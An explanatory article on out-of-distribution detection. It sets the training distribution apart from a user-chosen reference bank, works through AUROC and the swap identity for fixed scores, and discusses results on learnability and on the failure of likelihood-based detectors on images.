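# Relative and absolute out-of-distribution detection: how the choice of reference data changes what a detector measures

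## What does an out-of-distribution detector compare an input with?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a machine-learning model that differ from some body of data taken as normal. Engineers build most models on the assumption that inputs in use will resemble the training data, but often they don't. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that dates the name of the task to 2017, gives the example of a selfie uploaded to a classifier of food photographs. The classifier has no category for people, so it labels the selfie as a dish. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags the selfie, so that a person can look at it or the system can decline to answer.

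An out-of-distribution detector may compare an input with the model's training data or with a reference collection that a user has chosen. Standard tests use a single dataset for both, so it is easy to miss that these are different comparisons.

### Encoder, score and threshold

A detector for images usually starts with an encoder, a trained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. ResNet-18, a common small network, turns a photograph of a truck into 512 features. A scoring rule then reduces the features to one number, the score. One simple rule measures the distance from the new picture's features to the nearest features in a stored collection, so a truck whose features are close to those of stored trucks scores low. Finally, the detector compares the score with a threshold. With a threshold of 4, it accepts a picture that scores 3 and flags one that scores 5.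 *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind a widely used benchmark suite, defines the rule as flagging input x when its score S(x) ≥ λ, the threshold, so a higher score means more out-of-distribution. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) points out that some methods use the opposite convention, and changing the sign of the score converts between the two.

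To measure how well a detector works, testers pick one dataset, A, to count as in-distribution and another, B, to count as out-of-distribution, written A vs B. The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random input from B scores higher than a random input from A. If three images from A score 1, 2 and 3, and two from B score 2.5 and 4, the detector orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the detector separates the two sets almost perfectly but gives the higher scores to inputs from A.

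A detector with a high AUROC can still make bad errors on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it against Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, using the spread of the network's predicted probabilities as the score. The AUROC was 0.97, yet some clothing pictures got very low scores and some malformed digits got high ones.

The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of B that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of A. If that threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 images from A and 200 of 1,000 from B, FPR95 is 20%. Testers choose the threshold on held-out data, meaning images that were not used in training, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) describes. Published figures are comparable only if they count the same inputs as positives, and two releases of the same suite differ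 on this. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats in-distribution inputs as the positives, which gives the definition above. Version 1.5 treats OOD inputs as the positives, so FPR95 becomes the share of A that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of B. AUROC is the same under either convention.

### Three roles for data

Data enters an A vs B test in three places. The first is the encoder's training dataset, which comes from the training distribution. The second is whatever the detector compares a new input with. For many detectors this is a reference bank, a stored set of examples or their features that the detector treats as in-distribution. The third is the evaluation pair, A and B, whose scores are used to compute the AUROC.

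Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, keep these roles apart in their notation. They work with diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures, and they use a finished generator as an encoder. They write P★ for the distribution that trained the generator, and P and Q for the in-distribution and OOD datasets of the test. The training split of P also supplies the bank. For one set of features z₁, …, z_d, their score is

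s(x) = (1/d) Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / vⱼ

where μⱼ and vⱼ are the mean and variance of feature j over the bank. Suppose that a feature averages 10 in the bank, with variance 4. An input where the same feature equals 16 contributes 36/4 = 9 to the sum, while a typical contribution from an input drawn from P is about 1. P★ matters to this score because it shaped the network that computes the features. P matters because its images, passed through that network, supply μ and v. Swap the bank, and the same picture in the same network gets a different score.

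Most benchmarks use the same dataset to train the model, fill the detector's bank and supply A. In the CIFAR-10 test in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 classifier on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. A nearest-neighbour detector stores features of those training images as its bank. A consists of 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and B comes from other datasets, such as SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. Zhang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.93 for the nearest-neighbour detector on the group of B datasets that includes SVHN. This test can't show whether the detector succeeds at recognising what the classifier trained on or what resembles the bank, because both interpretations fit the result equally well.

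The same benchmark contains an exception, which the paper mentions in a footnote. It also evaluates CLIP and DINOv2, large general-purpose image models trained on very large datasets, but still uses ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the in-distribution set. For those two models, A is therefore not the same as the training data.

Many detectors have no bank. The oldest baseline uses only the classifier's highest class probability and treats a low value as a sign that the input may be out-of-distribution. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 such "sample-free" detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. As Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, detectors built on generative models have traditionally needed a new generator for every dataset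 that is to count as normal. The generator's training set then serves as the bank, and changing what counts as normal means training another generator.

### Absolute and relative detection

Write p★ for the density of the training distribution P★, and p for the density of the distribution P that the reference bank samples. An idealised version of each question then takes one line, with cut-offs τ★ and τ:

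- Absolute detection: x is out-of-distribution if p★(x) < τ★.
- Relative detection: x is out-of-distribution if p(x) < τ.

Nobody knows either density for real images, so a detector uses a score in its place. By definition, whether an input is out of distribution in the absolute sense depends on the data that trained the model, while in the relative sense it depends on the bank, whatever the model trained on. Retraining the encoder on new data therefore changes what counts as out of distribution in the absolute sense but not in the relative sense. Retraining may still make the detector better or worse at finding the relative answer, because it changes the encoder's features.

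Both questions appear in the literature as statistical tests of a single input. *TSRE* (2025), which proposes a detector for image classifiers, addresses the absolute question. Its null hypothesis is that the input comes from the distribution behind the training set. Rouzoumka and colleagues address the relative question, with the null hypothesis that the input comes from P, the evaluation dataset. They say explicitly that they do not use the generator as an oracle for P★.

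The answers can be exact opposites. Consider a model trained on faces and a detector that pairs it with a bank of house-number digits.

| Input | Absolute: does it come from the model's training distribution? | Relative: does it resemble the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| A face | Yes, in-distribution | No, out-of-distribution |
| A digit | No, out-of-distribution | Yes, in-distribution |

A photograph of gravel would be out on both counts. Nothing is in on both, because the faces and the digits do not overlap.

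Rouzoumka and colleagues use CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA (a set of celebrity faces) in turn as the in-distribution set and test each against four other datasets, which makes 12 pairs. They run all 12 with generators trained on CIFAR-10 and then again with generators trained on CelebA. In the CelebA run, the detector for SVHN vs CelebA is supposed to accept digits and flag faces, even though the generator was trained on faces. A perfect relative detector would score an AUROC of 1 on this pair. A perfect absolute detector would accept the faces and flag the digits, so its AUROC would be 0. On CelebA vs SVHN, where the roles are reversed, both would score 1.

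With a CelebA generator, the relative and absolute questions agree on the four of the 12 pairs that have CelebA as A and conflict on the two that have it as B. The other six pairs don't include CelebA, so the absolute question doesn't determine what AUROC a detector should get on them. In CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, for example, both datasets lie outside the training distribution. An absolute detector should flag everything, and doing that well doesn't imply any particular AUROC.

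The two questions are the same when the bank is a fair sample of the training data, because P and P★ are then the same distribution. Suppose instead that a model was trained on cats and dogs but its bank holds only cats. Every image in the bank is training data, but a dog is in-distribution in the absolute sense and out-of-distribution in the relative sense. An input can also be in-distribution without being in the training set. The 9,000 test images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark count as in-distribution, although the classifier was not trained on them, because they come from the same source as the training images.

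The distinction between relative and absolute detection concerns what someone wants to know, while the term "fixed score" describes how a detector computes its score. A fixed score comes from the model alone, with its direction set in advance, and does not change when the in-distribution set changes. The classifier's highest class probability, with its sign reversed, is an example. A fixed score can address the absolute question, and so can a detector with a bank if the bank holds training data. A tester can also apply a fixed score to a relative test, such as digits vs faces. Choosing the threshold from the digits' scores moves the cut-off but does not change the ranking of the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

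Text models show the same pattern. *Rainproof* (2022), a paper on detectors for text generators, distinguishes a "reference scenario", in which the detector has a set of normal examples, from one in which it compares the generator's output probabilities with a uniform distribution. The paper acknowledges that the uniform distribution is an ad hoc choice. The reference set consists of training examples, so the detector uses this bank for absolute detection.

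### Competing definitions

Much of the literature defines the task by the training distribution. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the early detector ODIN, starts from a network trained on data from one distribution and for that reason calls it the in-distribution. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) has inputs that differ significantly from the training data, with SVHN against a CIFAR-10 model as the example. Valdenegro-Toro is just as direct: the model's training set defines what is out. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) reports this as common practice and adds a telling observation, that evaluations of this kind do not depend on the model at all. They depend only on the task and the training dataset. (That paper goes on to favour a definition by whether the model fails, which is a different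 question from either of the two here.)

Zhang and colleagues instead start from a reference distribution. They say that earlier work, including the founding papers, lacked a formal definition, and they give one. Distribution B is out-of-distribution with respect to reference distribution A if, for any fraction of B less than the whole, some region contains more than that fraction of B and almost none of A. Their example is a picture of a car compared with a dataset of animals. By itself, this definition is relative and doesn't involve a model. However, the explanation that follows refers to a model trained on the reference distribution, which again treats the reference data and the training data as the same. *Out of distribution data*, a page in the documentation of the software tool DataEval, also does this in the phrase "the reference dataset used to train a model".

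*Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* (2022) takes a more explicitly relative view. An input that is out-of-distribution for one dataset may be in-distribution for another, so the label depends on both the input and the dataset. However, the method fine-tunes a network for each in-distribution dataset, so in practice each model is still tied to its reference dataset.

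Yang, Zhou and colleagues take a position between these in their survey. They define OOD inputs as coming from a distribution different from the training distribution, and let the meaning of "distribution" depend on the application. They also group OOD detection with related tasks that compare inputs with something other than the training distribution. Anomaly detection measures departure from a predefined normality. Outlier detection has no training phase, so it treats whatever most of the observations look like as in-distribution. Putting all these tasks in one framework is reasonable for cataloguing methods, but the survey doesn't label which questions are absolute and which are relative.

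According to the survey, the changes a detector should flag depend on the application, and the choice is mostly between two kinds. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look while their categories stay the same, such as a blurred photograph of a dog given to a classifier trained on dogs. Semantic shift is a change in the categories themselves, such as a photograph of a fox given to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. If X is the input and Y its category, covariate shift changes the distribution P(X) but not P(Y), while semantic shift changes P(Y) and P(X) with it. The survey recommends that detectors for most image classifiers flag only semantic shift, since a good classifier should handle blur. It makes an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a designer may prefer a model that rejects any input unlike its training data.

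Benchmarks grade difficulty partly on this basis. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD for CIFAR-10. Its 100 classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's, but both datasets come from the same older image collection and look alike, so a detector can use little besides the categories to tell them apart. SVHN is far-OOD because it shows digits instead of objects and also differs in colour and texture.

Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift makes an input out-of-distribution, and the disagreement affects results. Zhang and colleagues hold that a blurred dog is still in-distribution. When they add corrupted, restyled and re-collected ImageNet pictures to A, most detectors lose more than ten points of AUROC on near-OOD data, because they flag the altered pictures too. Valdenegro-Toro would count some of those flags as correct, since he treats even dogs of a breed missing from the training set as out-of-distribution.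 The formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* doesn't fully match its own benchmark. Read strictly, the definition would make drawings of dogs out-of-distribution for a dataset of dog photographs wherever the two do not overlap, but the benchmark counts such drawings as in-distribution. When a detector relies on a bank, somebody must likewise decide whether to include blurred dogs in it.

Large language models and other foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) raise a further difficulty for the absolute question because they have no single training distribution. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns a separate distribution to each stage of training, which are pretraining on a huge corpus, fine-tuning on instructions and answers, and further training on human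 preferences. An input is out of distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. A coding request in an odd format may be in distribution for pretraining, which includes plenty of code, but out of distribution for instruction fine-tuning. The absolute question therefore has to specify a stage. Developers also often keep the pretraining corpus secret, so nobody outside the company can assemble a representative sample of it. Comparing an input with whatever reference bank a user builds instead answers a relative question.

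Papers use the words "absolute" and "relative" in different ways. Rouzoumka and colleagues use "relative-OOD" for detection against a chosen bank. In "relative Mahalanobis distance", the word refers to a correction based on a background score. The relative angles in the title of the 2024 paper on held-out thresholds are a geometric device, and that paper addresses the absolute question. *Relative Scoring for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, calls a score relative when it compares an input with its predicted class or a background reference, and absolute when the score is read on one common scale. These are two ways of computing a score, and either could be used for the relative or the absolute question.

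## Why can a fixed score not adapt to a new in-distribution set?

A fixed score ranks inputs in the same order whichever dataset counts as in-distribution. If the two datasets in a test swap roles, every correct comparison therefore becomes an error, and vice versa.

### The swap identity

Let the images in A have scores a₁, …, aₘ and the images in B have scores b₁, …, bₙ. AUROC is a share of the mn possible pairs, with a tie counted as half:

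AUROC(A vs B) = [number of pairs with b > a + ½ · number of ties] / mn

AUROC(B vs A) = [number of pairs with a > b + ½ · number of ties] / mn

A pair with unequal scores adds 1 to exactly one of the two numerators. A tied pair adds ½ to each. Either way the pair adds 1 in total, so the numerators sum to mn, and

AUROC(A vs B) + AUROC(B vs A) = 1.

If A has scores {2, 4, 6} and B has scores {3, 7, 8}, AUROC(A vs B) is 7/9, because the 3 is higher than one A score and the 7 and the 8 are each higher than all three. With the roles swapped, AUROC(B vs A) is 2/9, because the 4 and the 6 are each higher than only the 3, and the 2 is lower than every B score. If the 3 were a 4, it would tie with the 4 in A, which counts as half, and the results would be 7.5/9 and 1.5/9.

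The identity requires the same score, direction and test samples in both tests. Retraining the network on B before the second test changes the score. Flipping the sign of the score for the second test changes the direction, and in the example it would raise 2/9 to 7/9. But a tester who flips the sign after seeing which direction works has used the outliers to build the detector. If the two tests draw different images from the same datasets, the sum will be close to 1 but usually not exactly 1.

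Rescaling the score doesn't help either. Subtracting the new in-distribution set's average score and dividing by its standard deviation keeps the inputs in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) works out which transformations of a score preserve AUROC and false-positive rates, and these include all strictly increasing transformations.

FPR95 has no such identity. It is 95% in both directions for two datasets with identical scores, but 0% in one direction and 100% in the other for two perfectly separated datasets.

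In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) trained PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is, on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. They then tested it against MNIST digits, treating improbable images as out-of-distribution. The average AUROC over five training runs was 0.097, well below the chance level of 0.5, because the model gave most digits a higher probability than most clothes. If MNIST were the in-distribution set instead, the same networks and images would give an AUROC of 1 − 0.097 = 0.903, so a model trained only on clothing would appear to be good at detecting clothing among digits.

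### Averages over several datasets

With K datasets there are K(K − 1) ordered pairs. They form K(K − 1)/2 couples, each made of a test and its swap, and each couple sums to 1. The average over all ordered pairs is therefore exactly 0.5. Adding a third dataset C, with scores {1, 5, 9}, to the earlier example gives these AUROCs:

| In-distribution set | A as OOD | B as OOD | C as OOD | Row average |
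|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = {2, 4, 6} | – | 7/9 | 5/9 | 0.67 |
| B = {3, 7, 8} | 2/9 | – | 4/9 | 0.33 |
| C = {1, 5, 9} | 4/9 | 5/9 | – | 0.50 |

A larger or better-trained network can change every entry in this table and the average of each row, but the average of all six entries stays at 0.5. The score would look useful in a benchmark that reported only the first row, and worse than guessing in one that reported only the second.

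Many benchmarks include only some of the swaps, and the identity then limits a fixed score's average. Of the 12 pairs that Rouzoumka and colleagues use, six are three tests and their swaps, and the other six use two datasets that appear only as outliers. If each dataset contributes the same test images in both roles, a fixed score must average 0.5 on the first six pairs and can reach at most 1 on the rest, so it can't average more than 0.75 overall.

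The 0.5 average limits the use of one fixed score for several relative questions. It is not evidence against using a fixed score for the absolute question, where an AUROC of 0 on digits vs faces can be the right result for a model trained on faces.

### What a bank adds

Unlike a fixed score, the best possible detector for a known pair of datasets changes when the datasets swap roles. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, write it as the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the density of the outliers at x divided by the density of the in-distribution data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more outliers at the same false-alarm rate. An image that is 20 times as likely under B as under A has a ratio of 20 when A is in-distribution and 1/20 when B is. Swapping the roles therefore reverses the ranking, so this ideal detector has the same AUROC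 both ways.

In practice, a detector seldom has access to p_ood. A bank is a sample from p_id, so it provides information about only one of the two densities in the ratio, but that is enough to make the score depend on what the user calls normal. Suppose dataset A has raw scores {1, 2, 3}, dataset B has {7, 8, 9}, and a bank drawn from either dataset has the same mean score as that dataset. A simple bank detector replaces each raw score s with |s − μ|, where μ is the bank's mean score.

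| Test | AUROC, raw score | Bank mean | Distances in A | Distances in B | AUROC, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vs B | 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
| B vs A | 0 | 8 | 7, 6, 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The network and its raw scores are the same in both rows. The two distance AUROCs can sum to 2 because |s − 2| and |s − 8| are different scores, so the identity doesn't apply across them. It still applies to each score separately, so a tester who swapped the roles but left the bank full of A images would get an AUROC of 0 on the second test.

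The raw score can flag only values that are too high, while the distance from the bank flags values that are too high or too low. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that such two-sided rules fit the usual format of one score and one threshold. For example, accepting raw scores between 1 and 3 is the same as accepting inputs whose raw scores are within 1 of the midpoint, 2.

They also use the two-sided idea to explain why a known fix for generative models works. The fix, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019, flags images whose probability under the model is far above or below the average for training images. Suppose that the true distribution spreads its probability evenly over a million images, and a slightly wrong model moves 1% of that probability onto 10,000 outliers. Each outlier then has a probability of one in a million, while each genuine image has 1% less than that. The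 model generates outliers only 1% of the time, but it gives every outlier a higher probability than any genuine image, so the one-sided score has an AUROC of 0. Scoring images by their distance from the training average gives an AUROC of 1, because all the genuine images are exactly at the average and the outliers are not.

When the outliers all lie on one side, distance from the mean can rank them worse than the raw score does. Let A have scores {0, 6, 6} and let a single outlier score 7. The raw score correctly ranks the outlier above all three points in A. The mean of A is 4, so the distances in A are 4, 2 and 2, and the outlier's distance is 3. Ranking by distance therefore puts the outlier below the point that scored 0, which gets one of the three pairs wrong.

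The mean can also be a poor summary of a bank. If A is {4, 5, 6} and B is {1, 2, 8, 9}, the raw score has an AUROC of 0.5 in both directions, because half of B lies below A and half above. A bank drawn from A has a mean of 5, and distance from that mean separates the two sets perfectly. A bank drawn from B also has a mean of 5, but every example in A is closer to 5 than any example in B, so the distance gives an AUROC of 0 on B vs A. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath discuss one remedy, which is to estimate how common each score is among the stored examples and flag the rare ones. Nearest-neighbour distances also deal with this problem.

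### Outliers that no bank can catch

If an image from A and an image from B both score 3, they are the same distance from any bank of scores. When the two datasets have the same distribution of scores, every detector that uses only that score has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever its bank contains. A bank of full feature vectors may still separate the datasets, because the vectors contain information that the score does not.

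Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that every detector has a weakness of this kind. Once its network and bank are fixed, a detector is a function that maps each input to one number, and in general many inputs share the same number. If we start from the in-distribution data and shift probability between inputs that share a score, we get a new distribution of inputs with exactly the same distribution of scores. The detector flags samples from the new distribution as often as it flags normal ones at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5. This holds even for a detector that uses the exact in-distribution density.

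Their example uses points on a plane, drawn from a standard two-dimensional normal distribution and scored by density, which depends only on distance from the centre. If outliers are made by moving every point onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre, the two sets are easy to tell apart on a plot. Neither the density score nor the two-sided version, which is computed from the same density, can distinguish them, because each point's density is unchanged.

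The proof shows that such outliers exist, but not that users will encounter them. The paper's moderate conclusion is that comparing detectors means little until someone specifies which outliers matter, because any detector misses some outliers in order to catch others.

Overlap between the inputs themselves is a harder limit than overlap between their scores. The same paper shows that any detector must make some errors if the in-distribution source could also have produced some of the outliers, and that this overlap can make AUROC a misleading measure of a model's quality. Its experiment used images generated by Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, as the in-distribution data, so the true density was known. A smaller copy of Glow was trained on 40,000 of these images and stopped early, so it fitted the data worse. Against CelebA faces, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96, but the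 poor copy had 0.98 because its errors happened to lower the density of faces more than that of generated images.

### Would more data help?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study detectors trained on more and more in-distribution examples but no outliers. They consider a collection of possible pairs, each with an in-distribution source and an outlier source. Detection is learnable over the collection if some algorithm's expected error is within ε(n) of the best available rule's error on every pair, where n is the number of examples and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

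Detection is not learnable over all possible pairs of in-distribution and outlier sources, because the sources in some pairs overlap. In the extreme case, the two sources are identical. If 10% of incoming inputs are then outliers, the best rule is to accept everything and be wrong 10% of the time, but if 90% are outliers, the best rule is to flag everything. In-distribution examples contain no information about that percentage, so an algorithm can't use them to choose the right rule, however many it has.

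Ruling out overlap isn't enough, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and a gap may contain normal inputs or outliers that were not in the training data. For the fully connected networks that Fang and colleagues analyse, detection is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but a 32 × 32 colour picture can take 256³⁰⁷² values, so the guarantee is of little practical use. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the extended version of the paper, covers AUROC as well as error rates and again concludes that an algorithm that works in all scenarios might not exist.

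*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result. It shows that detection over all non-overlapping pairs is still not learnable when the required number of examples can differ from pair to pair, with no common limit, and the algorithm can use any rule. When half of the inputs are outliers, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 25% on some non-overlapping pair.

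The same paper also gives a positive result for a detector that stores a bank of in-distribution examples. The detector accepts any input within a known distance τ of a stored example and flags everything else. If every outlier is more than τ from all in-distribution data, the detector never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the bank grows. If the in-distribution data also fit inside a region of known size, the same number of examples is enough for every pair in the collection. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for nearest-neighbour detectors.

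Near-OOD data, such as CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, may not leave such a gap, and Fang and colleagues warn that detection may then be unlearnable. But Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is learnable without a gap if the two sources do not overlap and the density of one cannot change too sharply. A smooth outlier density has to fall toward zero near the normal data, so few outliers lie close to the stored examples, and a small enough radius around each example excludes most of them.

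Nobody can check these assumptions directly for real photographs, and they may hold in one encoder's features but not in another's. If an encoder gives cats and dogs nearly the same features, no radius will let a bank of cats accept new cats and reject dogs.

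## Can a detector tell whether an input belongs to the model's training distribution?

A detector can often recognise inputs that are unlike the model's training data, but the scores designed for this purpose make large, systematic errors. The most direct of these scores can rate a whole dataset that was not used in training as more normal than the training images. Success is also hard to verify, because datasets from different sources usually differ in ways that a program can detect without using the model.

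### Four scores and their assumptions

Likelihood is the most direct score. An engineer trains a generative model, which estimates a density p(x) for every input x, and uses −log p(x) as the score, so a higher score means a less probable input. This assumes that the estimate is accurate even far from the training data, and that unusual inputs have low density. Researchers often take the logarithm to base 2 and divide by the number of values in the input, which gives bits per dimension. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so a picture at 3 bits per dimension has a total score of 9,216 bits.

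Perplexity is the equivalent for text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of L tokens y₁, …, y_L,

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) Σₗ log p(yₗ | y₁, …, yₗ₋₁) ).

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens at every step. Using perplexity as a detector assumes that unfamiliar text is harder to predict, which can fail when familiar text could continue in many ways or unfamiliar text is formulaic. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested a summarising model fine-tuned on BBC articles, using the perplexity of its own summaries as the score. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail the AUROC was 0.42, so summaries of these unfamiliar articles tended to have slightly lower perplexity than summaries of BBC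 articles. Perplexity did better in translation, with an average AUROC of 0.72 against 0.64 in summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to a sentence having fewer valid translations than an article has valid summaries.

Typicality deals with a peculiarity of data with many dimensions. Suppose that 3,072 values come independently from a standard normal distribution. The most probable single point has all its values at zero, yet almost every sample lies at a distance of about √3,072 ≈ 55 from it, because there is so much more space out there. A test for high density would therefore accept a point unlike any real sample. The typicality test, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, define it, flags a single input x when

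| H + log p(x) | > ε,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution and ε is a tolerance. This is the two-sided rule from the discussion of fixed scores, centred on the average for the training distribution. It assumes that normal inputs cluster around that average and that outliers don't. If a user replaces H with the average for some other dataset, the same test answers a relative question.

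The fourth score is reconstruction error. In the version for diffusion models that Heng and colleagues mention, the detector corrupts an input, uses the model to restore it, and measures how far the result is from the original. This assumes that a model restores well only what resembles its training data. But a plain, nearly uniform picture may be easy for any model to restore, so a low error could reflect the picture's simplicity rather than its similarity to the training data.

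### The likelihood failure

Confusing simple images with familiar ones is also a leading explanation for the best-known failure of likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed likelihoods for test images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.39, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits per image in favour of SVHN, which the model was not trained on. The whole SVHN histogram was shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few outliers did not cause the difference.

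The same thing happened with models trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, trained on celebrity faces and tested on SVHN, and trained on ImageNet and tested on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two other families of generative model had the same problem. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained networks changed almost nothing. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

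Heng and colleagues later replicated the failure with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, using a standard lower bound on the likelihood. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN was 0.091. They computed it on the training sets of both datasets, so the network gave most of its own training images a lower likelihood than pictures of house numbers. (By the swap identity, the same scores would give 0.909 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10.)

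The error occurs in only one direction. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN instead, SVHN got a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. SVHN therefore looked normal under both models, which suggests that the likelihood depended more on the kind of image than on the training data. Consistent with this, training on SVHN instead of CIFAR-10 improved the average for SVHN by 0.33 bits per dimension, from 2.39 to 2.06, which is less than a third of the gap between the two datasets under the CIFAR-10 model.

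According to the input-complexity explanation, simple pictures get high likelihoods whatever they show. Generative models exploit regularities such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours, and a smooth picture has more of these than a busy one. Single-colour pictures, the extreme case, needed only 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, far less than the average for either dataset. Likelihood ratios are meant to remove this effect by comparing the model with a background model, which can be as simple as a file compressor.

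Nalisnick and colleagues also give a more mathematical account, based on variance. Suppose that the model's density is a standard normal curve, and compare the average log-density of two datasets centred on zero. The difference is

average over Q − average over P★ = −½ (variance of Q − variance of P★).

If P★ has variance 1 and Q has variance 1/4, samples from Q have an average log-likelihood 3/8 higher than samples from P★, even though the model fits P★ perfectly. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximation of the same form holds for images. SVHN has nearly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but less variance in all three colour channels, so the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever values the network's parameters take. "Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" checks this by moving the pixels of both datasets toward mid-grey, which reduces the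 variance, and finds that the likelihoods rise. The approximation is crude, as the paper acknowledges, but it does predict the order of the datasets in the paper's ImageNet experiment.

A typicality test would flag many of the SVHN images, because their likelihoods are far above the CIFAR-10 average. It is less able to distinguish datasets whose average likelihoods are close. For example, the model trained on ImageNet gave the CIFAR images only modestly higher likelihoods than ImageNet's own.

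### Why a perfect density model can still fail

It would be natural to blame these errors on imperfect models and wait for better ones. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even an exact density would not be enough, because density depends on the coordinates that describe an object as well as on how common the object is. If an invertible function f re-encodes x as z = f(x), then in one dimension

density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|.

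The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. Suppose a pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. A dark pixel at 0.1 has density 0.2 and a bright one at 0.9 has density 1.8, so the dark pixel looks like the outlier. If the same pixels are stored as z = x², then f′(x) = 2x, so every pixel has density 1 and none looks like an outlier. If they are stored as z = x⁴, the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is 50 for the dark pixel and about 0.6 for the bright one. The ranking has reversed, although the pixels and their frequencies haven't changed.

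Le Lan and Dinh prove general versions of this. Under mild conditions, continuous data can be re-encoded to produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. With two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can also swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same problem because they use the same density, and in coordinates where the data are uniform, they accept every point.

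One of their examples uses ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels in an image are close to black, with values spread over 1,000 units of colour space, and about one in a thousand is white, with values concentrated in a single unit. Black and white then have the same density, so neither test flags the white pixels, which a viewer would notice immediately. Both flag a particular shade of dark grey instead.

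The argument assumes that, with unlimited data, whether something counts as an outlier should not depend on how it is encoded. Le Lan and Dinh grant that nobody designs encodings to fool detectors. To the objection that pixels are a sensible default, they reply that pixel values already depend on camera settings, processing and downsampling that nobody chose with outliers in mind. A more technical objection is that the proofs don't apply directly to digital images, because these are discrete and a one-to-one re-encoding of discrete data doesn't change the probability of any image. They answer that somebody still has to choose how finely to divide the values, or how to split a text into tokens, and this choice affects the probabilities.

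Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead blame errors in the model. If the source of CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, the true density of house numbers is zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model would flag them all. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two datasets are completely separate, since even slight random noise in the pixels would make both densities positive everywhere. This is hard to settle because nobody knows the true density of photographs. On either account, the likelihood an actual model assigns to a bitmap is a poor guide to whether the picture belongs to the training distribution.

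The coordinate problem also affects the idealised rule for absolute detection, p★(x) < τ★, and the relative rule, p(x) < τ. Anyone who applies either rule must choose coordinates as well as a cut-off.

### Membership in the training set

Whether an input belongs to the training distribution is a different question from whether it was in the training set. Membership inference attacks try to identify the individual examples used in training. People use them to look for private or copyrighted material in a model's training data, or to check whether the model trained on a benchmark's questions.

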